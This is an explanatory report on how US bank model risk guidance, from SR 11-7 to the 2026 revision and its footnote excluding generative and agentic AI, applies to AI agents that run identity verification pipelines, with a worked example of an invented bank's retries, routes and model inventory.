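# US bank model risk guidance (SR 11-7) and the governance of AI agents in identity verification

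## Bank identity checks, the agents that run them, and model risk

Know your customer (KYC) checks establish who a bank's customer is and what risk that customer poses. Model risk management is a separate discipline, in which a bank lists, tests, monitors and restricts the quantitative models it relies on. For fifteen years, the standard US text on model risk management was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. Online account opening involves both, because models judge whether the face in front of a phone camera belongs to the person on a driver's license. Banks are now trying out AI agents to run those models. Here, an agent is a program that chooses its own next step, such as retrying a failed check, switching to a different model or sending the case to a person.

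### What the identification rule requires

A federal regulation, 31 CFR 1020.220, requires banks to identify their customers (current text in eCFR, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*). A bank must have a written customer identification program that fits its size and type of business. This program is part of the bank's anti-money-laundering program, which the board of directors must approve, according to the federal deposit insurer's manual for examiners (FDIC, 2024).

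The central requirement is that the bank's procedures enable it to "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". Reasonable belief is a weaker standard than proof, and the rule sets no numerical threshold for it, such as a maximum share of impostors or a minimum accuracy for any test. Procedures need only be "reasonable and practicable", and each bank must fit them to its own risks, which depend on the accounts it offers, the ways customers can open them, the identifying information available, its location and its customer base.

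Before opening an account, a bank must collect the customer's name, address and identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. A US person must give a taxpayer identification number; a foreigner can give a passport number instead. The bank can verify the customer's identity after opening the account, "within a reasonable time." It may use documents, typically an unexpired government ID with a photograph, or other methods, such as comparing the customer's details with the records of a credit bureau or a public database. A bank that relies on those other methods must have procedures for customers who never appear in person. Selfies, liveness tests and face matching do not appear in the rule. Its lists of methods are open-ended, so a bank may use these tools, but it must judge for itself whether they support a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity.

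The rule also requires the program to include procedures for customers whose identity the bank cannot verify. These should describe when to refuse an account, what the customer may do with it while verification is pending, when to close it and when to file a suspicious activity report. For five years after making the record, the bank must keep a description of the documents it relied on, its other checks and their results, and how it resolved any substantive discrepancy. If an AI agent finds two different addresses for an applicant and settles the matter by querying another database, then on a plain reading it has resolved a discrepancy, and the bank must keep a record of how it did so.

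The banking agencies and FinCEN, the Treasury bureau in charge of the anti-money-laundering rules, remind banks that collecting the basic items is only a minimum, and that a good identification program does not by itself satisfy the rules on suspicious activity reports or sanctions. But the FDIC tells examiners in its manual that minor weaknesses alone do not make a program inadequate. A single impostor who gets through presumably would not lead to that finding, though a pattern might.

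### One application, step by step

Suppose someone applies for a checking account on her phone. She photographs her driver's license and records a few seconds of video of her face. *Agentic AI Microservice Framework for Deepfake and Document Fraud Detection* (Kubam, 2024) describes a pipeline of small independent services for such applications, and most of the steps below follow that design. A gateway checks that the files are the right type, and a preprocessing service finds the face and grades image quality.

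Next, optical character recognition turns the picture of the license into text, and the software compares the layout with a stored template for that kind of license and checks for signs of tampering. The liveness check then tests whether the camera filmed a live person. Fraudsters hold up printed photographs, replay videos or feed in deepfakes (AI-generated videos of a face). Kubam's detector checks for blinking and for inconsistencies between frames, and also uses specialized deepfake classifiers.

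Then the face match converts the face in the video and the face on the license into lists of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. A close match means only that the two faces look alike. A fraudster who puts his own photograph on a forged license will match, so the document check has to catch the forgery. A deepfake of the real license holder will also match, so the liveness check has to catch it.

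Database checks compare her name, date of birth, address and taxpayer number with outside records, and her name with the government's lists of known or suspected terrorists. Kubam's version also compares device data and location. Finally, a risk engine combines the results into a score, using fixed rules and a trained fraud model. A typical bank uses thresholds on the score to pass or fail applications, and sends the cases in the middle to a human reviewer, which is called escalation.

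Such a system's false acceptance rate is the share of fraudulent applications that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of genuine applications that it refuses. The two rates have different denominators. If a day brings 100 fraudulent applications and 9,900 genuine ones, passing 4 impostors gives a false acceptance rate of 4%, while turning away 99 honest people gives a false rejection rate of only 1%. A stricter threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. Engineers often report the equal error rate, the value at which the two coincide, and Kubam lists it among the metrics for the biometric tests. It is useful for comparing models but of little use for judging the threshold a bank actually runs. A case escalated to a reviewer has neither passed nor failed, so a bank can improve both rates at once by escalating more cases, though this takes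 more of its reviewers' time.

### The five agents in Kubam's framework

Everything so far could run as a fixed sequence. Kubam, an independent researcher in Dallas, adds a layer of five micro-agents, small programs with one task each, that decide how the sequence runs. (The journal issue carries a 2024 date, but the reference list includes a work from 2025, and the preprint dates from January 2026.)

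| Agent | What it does | Retries, reroutes or escalates? |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposer | Splits the verification into small operations that can run in parallel | None of these |
| Model selector | Picks the model variant for a step, trading speed against accuracy | Reroutes |
| Failure recovery | Detects operational failures and starts a retry or a fallback path | Retries and reroutes |
| Anomaly escalation | Flags uncertain or unusual cases for human review | Escalates |
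| Policy compliance | Monitors the workflow and constrains it under legal and company rules | None of these, but it can restrict what the others do |

The agents exchange messages over an event bus, a shared channel where each service posts what it has done and reads the messages relevant to it. Each agent also keeps some local context, so one step can influence the next.

Kubam does not explain how the agents are built. The model selector could be a single line of code that sends every dim image to the slower model, a trained classifier, or a large language model that reads a description of the case and reasons about it. The difference matters to a bank because anyone can read the line of code and predict what it will do, whereas a language model may choose differently on two near-identical cases, and its behavior may shift when its supplier updates it. Kubam's terms "autonomous decision-making"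 and "cross-step reasoning" suggest something more than fixed rules, but they could describe almost any design.

The word "failure" is also ambiguous. Kubam mostly describes the recovery agent as handling services that break down, and rerunning a liveness check because a server timed out seems harmless. But elsewhere the paper describes the pipeline adjusting to dim images, incomplete submissions and inputs that an attacker has deliberately distorted. If a low liveness score counts as a failure too, the agent gives applicants the first check rejected another chance to pass, and some of them are fraudsters. Kubam's test results for the framework don't separate retries after a breakdown from retries after a low score.

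### What banks have deployed

There is little public evidence of how far banks have adopted AI agents. In June 2026, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG found that 51% of the banks it surveyed were piloting them, according to PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026), which relays a Reuters report and mentions client vetting among the uses. The figure covers agents of every kind, and a pilot can be very small. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, recommend taking claims of adoption with "a pinch of salt", because the industry has no clear definition of AI agents and no way to measure their return.

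Goldman Sachs has given the most detail about what its agents would decide. In February 2026 the bank set out plans to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for client onboarding and trade accounting. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, chief information officer Marco Argenti says that ordinary rules already handle most cases, but exceptions, such as an ID that is about to expire, keep thousands of people busy. The agents review documents, extract names, decide whether to ask for another document, and work out whether a spouse who co-owns a company needs a separate check. Argenti calls these "micro decisions within boundaries" and says they come from reasoning rather than rules. This answers the question Kubam leaves open, for one bank at least. Goldman's agent is a language model that works alongside a rules system and under human oversight.

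*Banks eye agentic AI to streamline KYC workflows*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that JP Morgan was building an "agentic-first" onboarding system that would cut a process of up to five days to less than a minute. The bank planned to have it in production by the end of April. According to the fuller quotation in WatersTechnology's *How banks are utilizing new AI forms in their KYC process*, agents will orchestrate the onboarding, instead of AI tools being used inside an existing workflow. Both articles came out before the planned launch, so the time of less than a minute is a target.

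Citigroup uses an AI system to process documents before it opens accounts. Bautzer (2026), in *Citigroup says AI helps speed account openings and systems upgrades*, reports that the system cut document review by an hour, to 15 minutes, in the US part of the bank's services division. That division serves institutions and companies (PYMNTS, *Citi Used AI to Shrink a 60-Minute Document Review to 15 Minutes*, 2026), so the work is corporate paperwork and has little to do with selfies. Bautzer does not mention agents, but client onboarding and some KYC policies are among the first 50 processes that Citigroup has picked to review and automate.

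Suppliers are moving faster than this, at least in what they announce. Anthropic sells a library of about ten ready-made finance agents, one of them for KYC. According to Fortune (2026), each comes with its own connectors and subagents, and firms adapt it to their risk policies and approval chains. In *Reasoning agents enter the onboarding process for banks*, Patil, Bid and Basu (2026) of IBM expect orchestrator agents to replace today's sequential, siloed checks. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* describes "squads" of agents at leading institutions. Some agents retry failed tasks automatically, while others review the squad's output and rerun the work after minor problems such as a wrongly formatted input. McKinsey would have people handle only the hardest exceptions, typically less than 15 to 20% of cases, and puts the productivity gain at 200 to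 2,000%. McKinsey sells this kind of project, and such a wide range is hard to use as evidence. Still, its description of retries is close to Kubam's, so it is likely that designs of this kind are in circulation well beyond one paper. This evidence suggests that a consumer pipeline in which agents choose the liveness model and order the retries on their own is not far off, and parts of it are already on sale.

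### An invented bank

The pipeline in this example is invented, because no bank has published in detail how such a pipeline works. It receives 10,000 applications a day. It has three liveness models: a fast one, a slower and more accurate one, and one for poor light. It also has two document models, a quick one that compares layouts with templates and a slower one that looks for signs of forgery. Kubam's five agents run the pipeline. They may attempt each step up to three times and may switch models between attempts. The anomaly escalation agent sends 3% of cases to human reviewers.

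That comes to 300 cases a day that a person reviews and 9,700 that no one sees before the decision. The 3% is deliberately low. At McKinsey's ceiling of 15 to 20%, reviewers would get 1,500 to 2,000 cases a day, but that figure covers all financial-crime work, including company ownership and investigations, and checking a consumer's driver's license is simpler.

A route is the sequence of models, tools and attempts that one application passes through. With three liveness models and two document models, there are six possible pairings before any retries, and two applicants who arrive a minute apart may take different routes. The configuration is the set of models, prompts, tools, thresholds and routing rules in force at a given time, and it changes whenever the bank or a supplier changes any of them.

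### Model risk

SR 11-7 is a five-page cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2011), with a longer attachment, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011). The two agencies replaced it in April 2026 (OCC, 2026), so it can now serve only as a template for governing agents.

The 2011 guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or similar theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The agencies had credit underwriting, asset valuation and capital in mind, but a liveness model also fits the definition because it turns video into a score. Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model output. The harms the agencies list all fall on the bank. They are financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation, though the Federal Reserve dropped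 reputational damage from its examinations in June 2025. The list reflects the harm to an honest applicant who cannot get an account only indirectly, as lost business. A bank that follows the guidance to the letter therefore has a stronger reason to worry about false acceptances than about false rejections.

The Federal Reserve and OCC give two main causes of model risk, one of which is error. A model may rest on a poor choice of theory or sample, contain a coding mistake, or receive bad data. In the invented bank, a deepfake classifier trained on last year's fakes may accept this year's. The document model may also misread a digit in a date of birth, so that the database check, though working correctly, reports a mismatch for a genuine customer.

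The other cause is misuse. A sound model can still be dangerous outside the conditions it was built for. According to the agencies, banks may misapply a model deliberately, by extending it to a new product or market, or inadvertently, when markets or customers' behavior change. Agents add another way for this to happen. Suppose the invented bank tested its fast liveness model on daylight video from recent phones. One evening the queue grows, the model selector prioritizes speed, and the fast model receives a few hundred dim videos that should have gone to the model for poor light. Every model performs as well as its developers promised, but the bank passes more impostors than it did in the afternoon. In 2011, a person had generally put the model to its new use, and a supervisor could ask that person about it. Here the selector chooses a model for each application in a few milliseconds, and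 nobody at the bank decided to use the fast model on dim video.

Under the guidance, banks should also consider model risk in the aggregate. Several models may depend on one another, or share data and assumptions, so that one flaw affects them all. The invented bank's liveness check and face match both use the same few seconds of video, and a good enough deepfake may defeat both. If both document models were trained on the same forgeries, switching from one to the other on a retry adds less protection than it seems to.

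The agencies set out three elements for managing these risks. The first covers development, implementation and use: a clear statement of the model's purpose, documentation, an assessment of the data, and tests that include extreme inputs and the effect on other models downstream. The second is validation, which checks that a model performs as expected for its intended use and requires a degree of independence from the model's developers and users. Validation continues after launch and applies equally to models from vendors. The third is governance, under which a bank assigns roles, keeps an inventory of models and gives somebody the authority to restrict a model's use. The agencies accept that some risk remains even when this work is done well, and they also suggest limits on use, continued monitoring and cautious adjustments to a model's output. The extent of the work a bank needs to do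 depends on how much harm its models could cause.

The guidance's central principle is effective challenge, which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on their incentives, competence and influence. The Federal Reserve's 2026 text keeps this principle and the warning that a sound model can be misused.

Incentives deserve the most attention in identity checks. The Federal Reserve and OCC observe that users of a model are less likely to question results that work in their favor. At the invented bank, the team that has to bring in new customers will hear from honest applicants who failed the liveness check but not from impostors who passed it, and will press for a looser threshold or one more retry. Because that team would push only for looser checks, the bank also needs the model challenged by someone outside the team whose pay does not depend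 on the number of new accounts.

Competence is harder to supply when agents run the pipeline. A face recognition specialist can criticize the fast liveness model without knowing when the selector will call it, and an engineer who understands the selector may know nothing about deepfakes. Influence depends on rank and formal authority. A reviewer who discovers that the fast model fails on dim video must be able to stop the selector from using it in such cases, even if the team that likes its speed objects.

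## Whether the US guidance covers these agents

Since April 17, 2026, the US guidance on model risk has covered only some parts of a pipeline like the invented bank's. It covers the liveness models but not a language model that decides when to rerun them. It also doesn't cover a plain rule that does the same job, though for a different reason. Neither version of the guidance has had the force of law, but its scope still affects what an examiner is likely to ask and what standard a bank can adopt for its own work.

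### Fifteen years of guidance

The FDIC, which supervises state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System, adopted the 2011 guidance in June 2017 with only technical changes, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the guidance's replacement. From then on, all three federal bank supervisors used essentially the same text.

Banks then wanted to know how the guidance applied to their anti-money-laundering systems. The three agencies answered in April 2021, in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems*. They wrote that no statute or regulation defines a model for this purpose, so each bank decides which of its systems are models. They pointed banks to the 2011 guidance, which describes three components of a model: one takes in data and assumptions, one processes them into estimates, and one reports the estimates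 as useful business information. A system that lacks any of these may well not be a model. The agencies gave two examples of systems that probably were not models: a simple tool that flags transactions on a single factor, such as cash above a certain amount, and a system that totals a customer's cash transactions for the reports that banks must file.

The agencies were thinking mainly of transaction monitoring and did not mention identity checks. But a bank's identification program is part of its anti-money-laundering program, so their reasoning applies to identity checks too. A check that rejects every expired license uses only one factor, much like the cash tool. A face match that turns two pictures into a similarity score for the risk engine to use has all three components of a model.

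Some of the agencies' other remarks suit identity checks even better. They accepted that these models may need to be adjusted quickly as criminals change their methods, and that a bank often never learns whether the model was right. A bank could make changes that are less material without revalidating the whole model. They also said banks should not treat the statements in the guidance as "templates" or requirements. A bank that chooses to use the 2011 approach for its agents can therefore drop whatever does not fit.

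The 2021 statement says that the guidance, like all supervisory guidance, does not have the force of law. In practice, it seems to have been treated as more binding than that. The law firm Davis Polk writes that the 2011 text "was widely viewed as overly prescriptive", and in 2025 the OCC issued Bulletin 2025-26 to tell community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that examiners would not criticize a bank merely for how often it validated its models, provided its approach suited its risks. The OCC probably issued this clarification because some banks or examiners believed that annual validation was required.

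The OCC called that bulletin the first step in a wider review. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance and withdrew the 2021 statement. The OCC also withdrew the model risk booklet in its handbook for examiners. The new guidance has no section on anti-money-laundering systems, so only its general principles now apply to identity models.

### What changed in April 2026

The agencies say the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank whose models are numerous and complex, or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking. For identity checks, total assets are a poor measure of how much a bank depends on its models. An online bank with $10 billion in assets could easily receive 10,000 applications a day, like the invented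 bank, while a much bigger commercial lender might receive a few hundred. The online bank would have to rely on the exception for smaller banks to treat the guidance as relevant to it.

The definition of a model also became narrower. In 2011 a model was a quantitative method, system or approach that used "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The 2026 definition requires the method, system or approach to be "complex", and it lists only statistical, economic or financial theories, not mathematical ones. The agencies also expressly exclude simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic rules and software with "no statistical, economic, or financial theories underpinning their design or use".

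This could affect the invented bank's quick document model, which compares the layout of a license with a stored template. If it only measures the distances between printed fields and rejects any license that is more than two millimeters off, it uses geometry, which is mathematical but not obviously statistical. It probably met the 2011 definition of a model but probably does not meet the current one. If the bank chose the two-millimeter limit by studying the errors in thousands of genuine and forged licenses, statistical theory underpins the design, and the case for calling it a model is much stronger, even though the code could be the same.

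The agencies also introduced materiality as the main guide to how much oversight a model needs. Materiality depends on the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and the bank can measure it, for example by the size of the portfolio affected. Purpose is a matter of judgment, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier than others. In light of the model's materiality, the bank then considers its inherent risk, which grows with its complexity and number of critical assumptions. For a model it considers immaterial, a bank may do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

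Liveness models rank high when judged by their purpose, because they help a bank meet the identification rule. Their exposure is harder to assess when an agent chooses which model receives each application. Suppose the invented bank's model for poor light handles 200 applications a day when the bank assesses it. If the model selector later sends it 2,000 a day, its exposure grows tenfold without anyone at the bank deciding on the increase. A single assessment at approval would miss this change. The bank would need either a cap on the traffic each model may receive or an alarm when the traffic changes.

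The agencies state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This mostly repeats the existing legal position, since a footnote to the sentence cites each agency's existing regulations on the role of guidance. The footnote also makes an exception for violations of law and for unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

### Footnote 3

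In a footnote to the definition of a model, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They write that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for "any tools, processes, or systems not covered". They also confirm that the principles apply to traditional statistical models and to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

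The agencies say they excluded this technology because it is new and changing. They do not suggest that it carries little risk, and the footnote's third sentence rules out running agents without controls. But that sentence gives banks little guidance beyond referring them to their existing practices. The OCC's bulletin includes the exclusion but omits the third and fourth sentences, so a banker who read only the bulletin would miss the reminder about controls and the express confirmation that the guidance still covers ordinary AI models. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, interprets the third sentence to mean that banks should keep relying on their broader risk management for these tools.

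The third sentence applies to any tool that the guidance does not cover, not just AI, so it includes the deterministic rules that the definition leaves out. A bank that decides its retry rule is not a model still has to decide what controls the rule needs.

The guidance defines neither "generative" nor "agentic". The lack of a definition for "generative" seldom causes trouble, because hardly anyone would dispute that a large language model is generative AI. The lack of one for "agentic" could cause a good deal, because banks have no settled usage, as Alexander and Xiao's complaint about the industry's loose use of "agent" suggests. If "agentic" describes any software that chooses its own next step, then a small trained classifier that picks between three liveness models is agentic, and the guidance does not cover it. Under a narrower definition, which requires a system to plan, use tools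 and pursue a goal over many steps, the same classifier is an ordinary statistical model and is covered. A bank that wanted less scrutiny would have a reason to prefer the broader definition, and suppliers who like to call their products agents would encourage that choice.

It is also unclear whether the guidance covers the other models in a pipeline that includes an agent. The agencies exclude "models" that are generative or agentic and keep in "models" that are not, which suggests that a bank should look at each model separately. On that reading, which seems the better one, a liveness classifier stays covered no matter what calls it. The alternative is to treat the whole pipeline as a single agentic system outside the guidance. A bank could then remove a conventional fraud model from the guidance just by putting an agent in charge of it, which would mean less guidance for a riskier arrangement.

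### Four components of one pipeline

The table applies both definitions to four components the invented bank might use. The second is a fixed rule that allows up to three attempts when a server times out. The third is a selector trained on past cases to predict which liveness model will be most accurate for a given video. The fourth is a language model that reads a description of the case and decides whether to retry, reroute or escalate.

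| Component | 2011 definition | 2026 definition | After footnote 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness classifier | Model: it turns a video into a score | Model | Covered |
| Fixed retry rule | Probably not a model: it estimates nothing | Not a model: it is a deterministic rule | Not covered; the bank chooses the controls |
| Statistical model selector | Model: it predicts accuracy | Model, if it is complex enough | Covered, unless choosing a model makes it "agentic" |
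| Language-model agent | Depends on whether it produces an estimate | Depends on the same thing | Not covered, because it is generative; the bank chooses the controls |

The 2011 guidance had no exclusion for AI, so until April 2026 a bank had to decide the fourth case by applying the definition. The footnote now determines the answer, and would do so even without the word "agentic", because a language model is generative AI whatever job it does. "Agentic", which is undefined, makes the most difference to the third row.

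A single application can pass through all four. Suppose an applicant records her video in a dim hallway. The selector sends it to the fast liveness model, the server times out, and the retry rule runs the check again. The model then gives a score just below the threshold. The language model agent reads that the picture was dark and orders another attempt with the model for poor light, which she passes. She gets the account because the agent ordered that attempt. The guidance covers the two liveness models that scored her and arguably the selector, but not the retry rule or the agent.

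An examiner who asked only about covered models would see validation reports for the two classifiers. The guidance would not lead the examiner to ask how often the agent runs a second model on a rejected applicant, unless the examiner treated this as part of how the bank uses the classifiers, which there is a good argument for doing.

### Actions and estimates

One might object that neither definition covers agents, because a model produces an estimate, whereas an agent acts. When the recovery agent orders a retry, it sends a command that reruns the liveness check. The agent doesn't produce a number that anyone could compare with the truth.

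This is right for the timeout rule, which responds to a broken connection and would do the same for any applicant. A bank should still test that the rule stops after three attempts, as part of ordinary software testing.

The guidance applies to a retry after a low liveness score, because the retry is a use of a covered model, even when footnote 3 excludes the agent that ordered it. The score estimates whether the camera filmed a live person, and the bank acts on that estimate when it allows a retry. Similarly, a credit scoring model is still a model when a lender uses its score to refuse a loan. Both versions of the guidance address the use of models as well as their development, and both warn against misuse. If the developers tested the liveness model on one video per applicant, and the agent gives rejected applicants two more attempts, the bank is using the model in a way the developers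 did not test.

The objection also fails for the statistical selector, because everything it does before its final choice is estimation. It predicts how accurate each liveness model will be on the video, then picks the model with the highest predicted accuracy.

The language model is the hardest case. The most sensible test is whether the bank uses a number that the language model produces. If the bank has it rate from 0 to 100 how likely an applicant is to be genuine, and passes everyone above 80, the output is an estimate. The input could be a written description, because the 2011 definition covered qualitative inputs as long as the output was quantitative. If the language model only returns the word "retry", the definition fits badly. Internally, the language model still calculates a probability for each possible next word, and one could call those probabilities quantitative estimates.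 But then a language model that drafts a birthday greeting for a customer would also count as a model, and the definition would be too broad to be useful.

The objection is therefore partly right about what agents are, but the guidance still covers their effects. When an agent decides how often a covered model runs and on which videos, a bank cannot assess how well that model performs in use without considering the agent.

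### What still binds a bank

None of this changes a bank's legal duties. The identification rule requires a bank to be able to form a reasonable belief that it knows who each customer is, and it makes no exception for decisions by agents. If retries let through so many impostors that the bank's procedures no longer support that belief, the bank is violating a regulation, and examiners can object without relying on model risk guidance.

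The rules on anti-money-laundering programs also apply whatever a bank calls its software. In a 2021 statement, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies described these rules as requiring a reasonably designed program that includes internal controls and independent testing of compliance. (A bank should check the current text of the rules for later amendments.) Validating a model can contribute to the independent testing and vice versa, and the agencies did not want banks to do the same work twice. They wrote that a bank had to manage a system's risks soundly whether the system was a model, a tool or an application. The 2021 statement is no longer in effect, but the duties it explained came from regulations and did not depend on it.

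Independent testing is probably the most useful of these duties for agents, because it requires somebody outside the team that runs the program to examine it. But it does not fully replace validation. A tester who checks whether the bank followed its own procedures may report no problem if every retry was within the limit of three attempts, while a validator would ask whether three is a sensible limit.

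The agencies can also act against unsafe or unsound practices (broadly, conduct imprudent enough to expose a bank to abnormal risk of loss), but the trend is toward restraint. The OCC has revised its enforcement policies to focus on issues that materially affect safety, soundness and legal compliance, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. It may now act against a large or complex bank for practices that would not draw a similar response at a community bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for criticizing banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. An examiner who finds the invented bank's retry policy careless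 would presumably need to tie it to a breach of the identification rule or to material harm, and a few hundred dim videos on one evening might not be enough.

### The promised request for information

In April 2026 the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request is a published list of questions and imposes no rules. The Daily Record (2026) describes it as a way for agencies to gather input before deciding whether to act. The OCC's April bulletin commits the agencies only to this request. However, Davis Polk told clients that future guidance would set out model risk principles for AI, and Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) treats the plan as a signal that formal guidance was coming.

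The OCC repeated the plan in a risk report in May. According to Goodwin, the OCC also said in that report that banks might consider expanding their use of generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions", and listed validation among the challenges because the industry's methods were still evolving. The request was still only planned on July 9, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. Guidance may come long after the request. The agencies published a request for information with the 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models, and issued the revised guidance five years later.

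Examiners have begun asking questions about AI anyway. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use when they inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In October, three federal regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

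The most substantial response so far is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin that the agency issued alone on November 4. It gives OCC examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", a recent executive order's term for what the government used to call artificial intelligence. The term includes quite ordinary software, but the OCC (2026) says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already deals with the rest. The framework therefore covers much of what footnote 3 left out.

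The framework does not put banks under new obligations. The OCC does not expect them to assess their own systems against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But banks can learn from it what examiners may ask. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under the framework, certain model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems, and that the scope, frequency and independence of the work may vary with the possible consequences, how fast the system changes, and how much its behavior varies between runs. Seven months after leaving agents out of its model risk guidance, the OCC was cautiously telling its examiners that the same principles could be a starting point for agents.

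The framework also avoids the problem of actions and estimates. A bank may classify a system by the potential consequences of failure, the amount of agency transferred to it and the degree of human oversight, instead of by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. The OCC calls a rule-driven program an agent here, which weakens the argument that "agentic" in footnote 3 refers only to language models. The example does not settle the point, because the framework is for OCC examiners and cannot amend guidance that three agencies issued together.

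At the invented bank, a fixed rule that retries the liveness check after every low score falls outside the April guidance if no statistical theory went into it. Under the November framework, the same rule could take priority over a language model that drafts notes for reviewers, because a retry can turn a refused application into an open account.

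## The model inventory: deciding what counts as one entry

A bank that wants to apply the 2011 approach to its agents has to start with a list of what it runs, which model risk managers call the inventory. Validators use it to see which models are due for testing, and executives can use it to see which products depend on a flawed model, such as the face match. An inventory is easy to draw up for forty credit models that each produce one kind of score. It is harder for a pipeline in which five agents keep recombining the same few models, because it isn't obvious what a single entry should describe.

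### What goes into an entry

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to list the models they were using, were developing or had recently retired. Each line of business could keep its own list, but somebody had to maintain one for the whole firm, to help the bank assess its aggregate model risk.

SR 11-7 gives "general guidelines" for what an inventory entry should contain, though the level of detail may vary. An entry should describe the model's purpose, the products it serves, its actual or expected usage and any restrictions on its use. The agencies also thought it useful to list the inputs and their sources, the outputs and their intended use, and the underlying components, which may include other models. The entry should show whether the model is working properly, when it last changed and whether the bank has made any exceptions to its policy. The other items are the people responsible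 for development and validation, the dates of completed and planned validation, and the period for which the bank expects the model to remain valid.

Under the same guidance, model owners, who are accountable for their models' use and performance, should promptly report new or changed models. Internal auditors should assess whether the inventory is accurate and complete.

In 2026 the Federal Reserve and OCC, joined by the FDIC, cut the passage on inventories to two sentences. They call it "common industry practice" to keep comprehensive information on models under development or in use, and they say an effective inventory holds enough information to understand the risks of models individually and in the aggregate. They dropped the list of fields and no longer mention recently retired models. Leaving out retired models matters for identity checks because a fraud may come to light months after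 the bank has replaced the model that let the fraudster in. A bank designing an inventory for agents will find the withdrawn text more useful.

### 546 routes

The 2011 guidance has one rule on what counts as an entry. If a variation of a model warrants a separate validation, the bank should list it as a separate model and cross-reference it with the other variations. The rule works well for the invented bank's three liveness models. The one for poor light has its own purpose and probably its own weaknesses, so validators would test it separately, and the bank would give it its own entry with references to the other two.

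Retries make the rule much harder to apply. The agents may attempt each step up to three times, using any model each time. With three liveness models, there are 3 sequences of one attempt, 9 of two and 27 of three, or 39 in total. With two document models, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. Any liveness sequence can occur with any document sequence, so an application can take 39 × 14 = 546 routes. Order matters because a video that fails the accurate model and then passes the fast one should worry a bank more than the reverse. Including retries of the face match or the database checks would raise the total.

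Every route arguably warrants its own validation. An applicant who passes the accurate model on the first attempt gives the bank better evidence than one who fails it twice and then passes the fast model, even though both pass the liveness check.

But there are far too few applications to validate 546 routes on real cases. If the 10,000 daily applications were spread evenly, each route would receive about 18 a day. If 1% of applications were fraudulent, the average route would receive a fraudulent one every five or six days. The six routes without retries would probably handle most applications, and some of the longest routes might go unused for weeks. The bank could instead automatically run a stored set of test videos and documents through every route. That would measure how each route performs on the test set, but not which applicants the agents send down it.

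If the bank adds a fourth liveness model, the number of routes also more than doubles, from 546 to 1,176, because the number of liveness sequences rises from 39 to 84.

The rule suits variations that developers build one at a time. All 546 routes come from five models, the agents that choose among them and the limit of three attempts, and a bank can list these instead of the routes. It then has to decide whether an entry should cover a component, an agent or the whole configuration.

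### Components, agents or the whole configuration

Listing each component separately is closest to what banks already do. The example bank would have eight entries: three liveness models, two document models, the text recognition software, the face match and the fraud model in the risk engine. Each has an owner, a supplier and a test record. If another department also uses the face match to reset passwords, its entry can show that use.

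A component's entry doesn't show how the agents use it. The fast model's entry may restrict it to well-lit video, but it doesn't show how many dim videos the selector sent to that model last night. It can also be hard to tell which results belong to a component. In the paper's text, Kubam credits a document model with 96.1% accuracy in telling genuine documents from forgeries, but the accompanying table gives 96.1% as the result for the full pipeline with its agents and 91.2% for text recognition and template checks. If the table is right, listing 96.1% in the document model's entry would credit the model with almost five points that came from the rest of the pipeline.

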